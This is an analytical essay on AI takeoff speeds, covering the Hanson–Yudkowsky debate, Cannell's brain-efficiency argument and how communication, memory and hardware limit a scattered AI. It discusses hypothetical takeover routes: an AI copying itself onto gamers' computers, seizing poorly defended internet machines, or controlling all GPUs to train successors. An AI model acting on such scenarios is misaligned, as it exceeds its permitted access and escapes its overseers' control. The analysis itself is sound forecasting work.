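The conclusion assumes that an AI can use an extra computer only by making it part of the same mind. If the extra computer could hold a complete copy of the AI, the copies would need to exchange no more information than two colleagues do. The argument also doesn't cover growth inside data centres, where links between computers are fast.

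### The takeoff debate of 2008

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in blog posts whether one AI could improve itself quickly enough to overtake everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the exchange. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something more like the agricultural or industrial revolution, with many people inventing and improving technologies over decades or centuries.

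Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself and then suddenly dominates most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public its first computer mouse in 1968, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart planned to use such tools to invent better ones faster, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team never came close to displacing anyone. Hanson concluded that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* also suggests that change would be gradual, because systems with more interacting parts tend to improve more smoothly and the world economy has the most parts of all.

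Yudkowsky thought an AI would differ from Engelbart's team because it could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008) he compared this to reinvesting the returns on a bond. If a constant effort produces improvements at a rate m, capability y grows steadily, as y = mt. If capability itself drives the improvement, then

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = m\,y,\qquad y = e^{mt}$$

He expected such a loop either to peter out or to speed up beyond what people could follow, because only an unlikely balance of diminishing returns would keep it at a pace they could. One reader objected that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't separate slow growth from fast growth.

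The need to communicate would weaken the link between resources and results in this equation. Suppose m is 1 per month and y starts at 1. If the rate of improvement is proportional to y, then y reaches about 163,000 after a year. If machines lose so much time to synchronising that the rate rises only with the square root of y, then y reaches 49. Communication could therefore slow takeoff greatly, but only if most of the growth comes from adding machines that have to stay synchronised.

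Yudkowsky's own scenario didn't require that. He suspected that a well-designed, medium-sized cluster could think much faster than a person, even with less total computing power than a brain. He also doubted that minds work better in pieces. If they did, he wrote, evolution would have given humans four chimpanzee heads arguing with each other. This is a weak argument, since evolution had no easy path to four heads and did produce many animals that live and work in groups. Elsewhere in the debate he suggested that one AI might take over "all the poorly defended computing power on the Internet" and then defend it against rivals, but he didn't discuss there how useful those computers would be over slow connections.

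### One mind or millions

That question came up in 2012 on LessWrong, a discussion forum, after Jacob Cannell, an engineer who studies both brains and AI hardware, described an AI that starts out in video games and copies itself onto players' computers. Another commenter objected that machines sharing one computation soon spend more time synchronising than working. The commenter said that companies like Google built their own data centres because of limited bandwidth and latency, and that at some point coordinating one more node takes more work than the node contributes.

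Cannell agreed that this limits a single mind, and said he had used the same point to argue against very fast takeoff. But he was imagining millions of separate minds, each on its own gaming PC. He argued that human organisations already work with little bandwidth and long delays, and that the internet is far faster than speech.

The other commenter asked why anyone should fear an AI that performs about as well as a human organisation. Cannell replied that he had never claimed it would do only that well. The commenter also doubted that communication mattered so much, since organisations wouldn't become 400,000 times more effective if people could exchange 50 megabytes a second. That is surely right, but it supports Cannell as much as the commenter, because if extra bandwidth would help organisations so little, a society of AIs might work almost as well with less.

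The remaining disagreement was over whether a capable mind could fit on one ordinary computer. Cannell guessed that human-level AI would need 10 to 100 of the best GPUs of 2012, or a single GPU from about 2020. The commenter offered to bet against this. The best gaming card of 2020 has 24 gigabytes of memory, about a seventeenth of what GLM-5.2 needs at 4 bits per parameter. Smaller models fit, so Cannell's society could exist on home computers today. Its members would be much less capable than the leading models.

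### Cannell's argument from brain efficiency

By 2022 Cannell expected a brain-sized AI to need much more hardware. In *Brain Efficiency* he argued that the brain is already close to the practical limits of physics, and that this makes a very fast takeoff less likely. If the brain used a million times more energy than necessary, computer hardware could improve a million-fold after AI reached human level. That might normally take two decades, but AI researchers could do it much faster. Cannell estimated that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size, and that 2021 GPUs were within a factor of ten to a hundred of theirs. Reaching human level would then use up most of the possible improvement.

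His hardware estimate depends on communication between processors and memory. A single 2021 GPU could do roughly as much arithmetic as a brain, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory. About 1,000 linked GPUs could hold a brain-sized network, and they would have enough arithmetic speed for 1,000 copies of it.

Running one copy alone would waste a great deal of energy. By Cannell's figures, reading 10¹⁵ bits of connection strengths from memory 3 centimetres away takes about 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second draws 300 kilowatts. If 1,000 copies share each reading, the power falls to 300 watts per copy, for the same reason that a GPU serves many users more efficiently than one. In the discussion that followed, Cannell added that a million GPUs would run more copies but wouldn't make any of them think faster.

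His argument against fast takeoff therefore implies that human-level AIs would arrive in large numbers, but that many would be copies of one another. He estimated that the GPUs NVIDIA made in 2021 had the arithmetic speed of about 5 million brains. But they had only a thousandth of a brain's memory for each brain's worth of speed, so they could have held only about 5,000 different brains.

The claim that brains are near the physical limit is disputable. Levy and Calvert's model neuron uses about 100 million times the theoretical minimum energy per bit. Much of the gap comes from what each side counts. Cannell treats a synapse as multiplying numbers with up to 8 bits of precision, which needs far more energy than the minimum for a single bit. He also includes the energy of sending signals along the wiring. If thinking doesn't require that precision, the brain has more room for improvement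 than he allows.

His hardware estimate also assumes that a human-level AI would be about as large as a brain. Seven of NVIDIA's GB300 racks, with about 500 GPUs in total, could hold his 10¹⁵ bits in memory. At 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.2 takes up about a 300th as many bits. The argument against scattered AI is much weaker if models that size, or ones small enough for a gaming card, can eventually do the work of a skilled person.

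### Does inefficiency hold a machine back?

Critics replied that an AI doesn't have to be efficient to be powerful. One asked why anyone would care if an AI used 10,000 times as much energy per computation as the mathematician John von Neumann, provided it was smarter than him and thought a thousand times faster. Another compared an inefficient AI to a nuclear bomb, which is dangerous even though an antimatter bomb would be far more efficient.

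The critics also said that energy is less than a tenth of the cost of computing. Patel and Nishball's figures for 100,000 H100s are roughly consistent with this, since four years of electricity would cost about an eighth as much as the servers. Cannell replied that energy still matters through speed and scale. He put power and cooling for one human-level agent at about $2,000 a year, and the full cost of renting its hardware at $5,000 to $20,000. The agent would then be perhaps ten times cheaper than a programmer, but hardly cheaper than a low-paid manual worker.

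Both sides agreed that a thousandfold disadvantage in energy use wouldn't prevent human-level AI and that a billionfold one would, so they mostly disagreed about what happens after AI reaches that level. The price of electricity may be a poor guide to that, because a company that can easily afford another gigawatt may have to wait years for the connection. Energy can therefore slow growth even when it is a small part of the company's spending.

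A related reply was that a superintelligent AI could build a brain the size of a factory. Cannell answered that the largest AI computers are already that big. He then estimated the hardware needed to match 10 billion people, at 10 GPUs and 10 kilowatts per person. That comes to 100 billion GPUs and 100 terawatts, roughly 30 times the world's average electricity generation. This rules out that particular takeoff on ordinary hardware, but the 10 billion target is arbitrary. Matching 10 million people would take 100 gigawatts and 100 million GPUs, still several times the world's stock of AI chips in late 2025. Matching 100,000 skilled researchers would take a million GPUs drawing 1 gigawatt, a system that a large company can now build.

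Cannell's efficiency argument is strongest against the idea that AI could become millions of times more powerful within days on existing hardware, but much weaker against the idea of a takeoff over several months by a company with a large data centre.

### How much people achieve by talking

Cannell's 2012 answer can be tested against how fast people communicate. *Brain Efficiency* allows about 10 bits per word and 5 words a second, or 50 bits per second, which is faster than ordinary conversation. The table compares this rate with the links described earlier.

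| Channel | Bits per second | Multiple of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Human speech | 50 | 1 |
| One AI writing 30 tokens a second | 960 | 19 |
| Home internet upload | 60 million | 1.2 million |
| Corpus callosum, middle estimate | 600 million | 12 million |
| Data-centre network, one 2026 GPU | 1.8 trillion | 36 billion |

By these estimates, the two halves of a brain exchange about 12 million times as much information as two people in conversation. Speech could never join two people into one brain, but two people can build a house together because each can do a lot of thinking before needing to speak. Machines in low-communication training similarly do a lot of work between exchanges.

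Firms and science extend this to very large groups. The biggest private employers have more than a million staff, and a 2015 physics paper on the mass of the Higgs boson listed more than 5,000 authors. Scientists who have never met build on each other's work through papers of perhaps 10,000 words. At 10 bits per word, such a paper contains 100,000 bits, which a home connection could upload in under two milliseconds. The comparison slightly overstates what low-bandwidth channels can do, because modern firms and laboratories also have computers that exchange far more data than their staff do.

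In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell argues that people became so much more capable than other apes mainly because language let them pass on what they learned. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky had warned against counting the same success twice. If people reached the Moon because there are many of them and they can write, that achievement can't also be evidence of how powerful a single human brain is.

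Yudkowsky also argued that human groups use their members' abilities inefficiently, citing Garry Kasparov's chess match against "The World". In 1999 more than 50,000 people voted online on moves against Kasparov, then the world's highest-ranked player, and lost. They had far more total brainpower than he did but couldn't combine it well enough to win. But Kasparov needed four months and 62 moves to beat them, and he put an unusual amount of effort into the game. With discussion, expert advice and a vote on each move, the crowd played much better than almost any of its members could have alone, though not as well as Kasparov.

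AI copies would have some advantages over a human crowd. Copying an AI's parameters preserves everything it has learned, while an engineer's skills are lost at death unless they were put into words. Copies can also write faster than people speak, and they can exchange files directly. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

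But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each attempt at a problem has an independent 1% chance of success and a correct answer is easy to recognise. A hundred attempts then have a 63% chance of producing a correct answer, and 500 attempts have a 99% chance. If all the copies misunderstand the problem in the same way, extra attempts add nothing. A human group has more varied training and experience, so it may do better on such a problem with fewer members.

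### When more copies stop helping

Some work has to happen in order, however many workers are available. A proof may need one result before anyone can start on the next, and an engineer can't study a test that hasn't finished. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the largest possible speed-up. If a fraction s of the work must happen in sequence and N workers share the rest, then

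$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s+\dfrac{1-s}{N}}$$

Suppose a project would take one copy 100 days, and 5% of the work must be done in sequence. Those 5 days remain no matter how many copies join, so the project can never go more than 20 times faster. The last column of the table adds ten minutes of coordination for every copy, during which the whole project waits.

| Copies | Days without coordination cost | Days with coordination cost |
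|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 12.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 74.5 |

In this example, the best number of copies is about 117. Each copy beyond that delays the project more than it helps, as the commenter predicted in 2012.

A faster network would help only if the ten minutes were spent sending data. For AI copies that exchange text, reading would probably be a bigger burden than sending. Suppose 1,000 copies each write 30 tokens a second and all of them read everything. The combined text is only about 1 megabit per second, which a home connection can easily receive. But each copy has to read 30,000 tokens a second, enough to fill a 500,000-token memory in 17 seconds. If the model has 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, reading at that rate takes more arithmetic per copy than two H100s can do at peak speed.

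Copies could avoid this by working in small groups and sending summaries to the others, as people do in firms. The summaries would leave things out, so a copy might waste days because it never learned of another group's result. Better organisation can reduce this loss far more than better cables can.

The sequential part gets shorter only if each copy works faster, which gives data centres a clear advantage. Leyten's scattered GLM-5.2 wrote about 30 tokens a second, compared with Baseten's 186 or more for GLM-5 on closely linked hardware. If the 5 sequential days were spent entirely on writing at the slower speed, the faster system would need less than 20 hours. Communication therefore limits a scattered AI most on long chains of reasoning with a model too large for one machine. Faster writing makes no difference if the sequential part is spent waiting for a laboratory experiment or a customer's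 decision.

### Three routes to fast growth

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* distinguishes between investing in more computing power, faster computers and better algorithms. For an AI spread across a network, a more useful distinction is between training a larger model, running more copies and improving algorithms, because these require very different amounts of communication. The table uses a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 and a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. The size of the new program is an assumption.

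| Route | What has to cross the network | Size | Upload time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a larger model | A full gradient at every step | 2.7 TB | 4 days per step |
| Running more copies | The parameters, once per copy | 671 GB | 25 hours per copy |
| Improving algorithms | A program, once per improvement | 1 MB | 0.1 seconds |

**Training a larger model** is the route that communication constrains most. Low-communication methods greatly shorten the four days, but an AI would still need enough computers to do the arithmetic. Matching Grok 4's training computation in 100 days would take about 24 times Folding@home's peak speed.

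In a 2023 essay, Cannell estimated how quickly an AI could train its successors if it controlled every high-end GPU in the world. He estimated that training a human-level AI takes 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP and assumed that each further level of capability takes ten times as much. There were fewer than a million such GPUs at the time. The next table repeats his calculation with the 15.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in late 2025, assuming that every GPU runs at peak speed and never waits for data.

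| Training computation, FLOP | 1 million GPUs | 15.7 million GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 28 hours | 2 hours |
| 10²⁷ | 12 days | 18 hours |
| 10²⁸ | 4 months | 7 days |

With Cannell's original figures, an AI that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train couldn't produce a successor one level higher within a week. Hardware has since grown enough that it could in theory, but communication could still prevent it. Cannell estimated that without very efficient distributed training, each cycle would take 10 to 100 times longer, which would stretch an 18-hour cycle to between one and ten weeks. Epoch AI's rule for DiLoCo implies a smaller penalty, about sixfold for 10,000 nodes, but nobody has tested the method at that scale.

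Controlling all the GPUs is a much less realistic assumption than perfect communication. They belong to many owners, and Cannell points out that operators monitor large systems closely. An AI, or a company using one, could get new chips instead, but each generation takes months or years to design and manufacture. The supply of suitable hardware therefore limits training more than the network does.

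**Running more copies** needs almost no communication once each machine has the parameters. Yudkowsky thought this kind of growth might be enough for a takeoff, because an AI could buy or take over existing computers without waiting for better chips. He compared adding hardware to adding uranium to a nuclear pile, which suddenly sustains a chain reaction once it is large enough. But he saw hardly any way to estimate how likely this was.

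Memory is the main obstacle to running complete copies of a large model on ordinary computers. A model like GLM-5.2 doesn't fit on a gaming card, and splitting it between homes adds a network delay to every token. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could hold 12,500 complete copies, one per server. If each server handled 50 requests at once, the cluster could work on 625,000 at a time.

A company that has just trained a powerful model already owns such a cluster and can switch it from training to running copies. It would gain far more from this than from thousands of home computers. The objection about slow connections doesn't apply, because the copies would all be in one data centre. The growth would stop when the cluster was full, unless the company could get more chips or the model could do the same work with less memory.

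**Improving algorithms** is the hardest route to assess. A better method may fit into a short program, so the network barely limits sharing it. People disagree about how large the improvements could be. Cannell doubts that researchers will suddenly find a method thousands of times more efficient. He argues that evolution selected among designs for hundreds of millions of years, and that human researchers rediscovered the same general solution, neural networks. He thinks that "a few" tenfold improvements may remain, but that building a powerful AI at all will use up many of them.

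One reply was that Albert Einstein contributed far more to science than an average person with much the same brain, so better software could achieve a lot without more hardware. Another commenter expected a tenfold to thousandfold improvement from software alone, with roughly a hundredfold gain over 6 to 12 months. That is slower than a takeoff in days, but still extremely fast compared with any other technology. Neither claim has much direct evidence behind it.

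A good idea usually needs hardware before it has any effect. A better training algorithm, for example, does not improve an existing model, so someone has to train a new one. Researchers can test many ideas in small, separate experiments on scattered machines, but a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The final test then needs the same large cluster as a normal training run, and competes with the owner's other uses for that cluster.

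Better algorithms can also make slow links less of a problem, as DiLoCo did for training and leyten's drafting did for running a model spread across a network. People found both within a few years, and an AI good at research might find more, so today's communication limits are a poor guide to those it would face.
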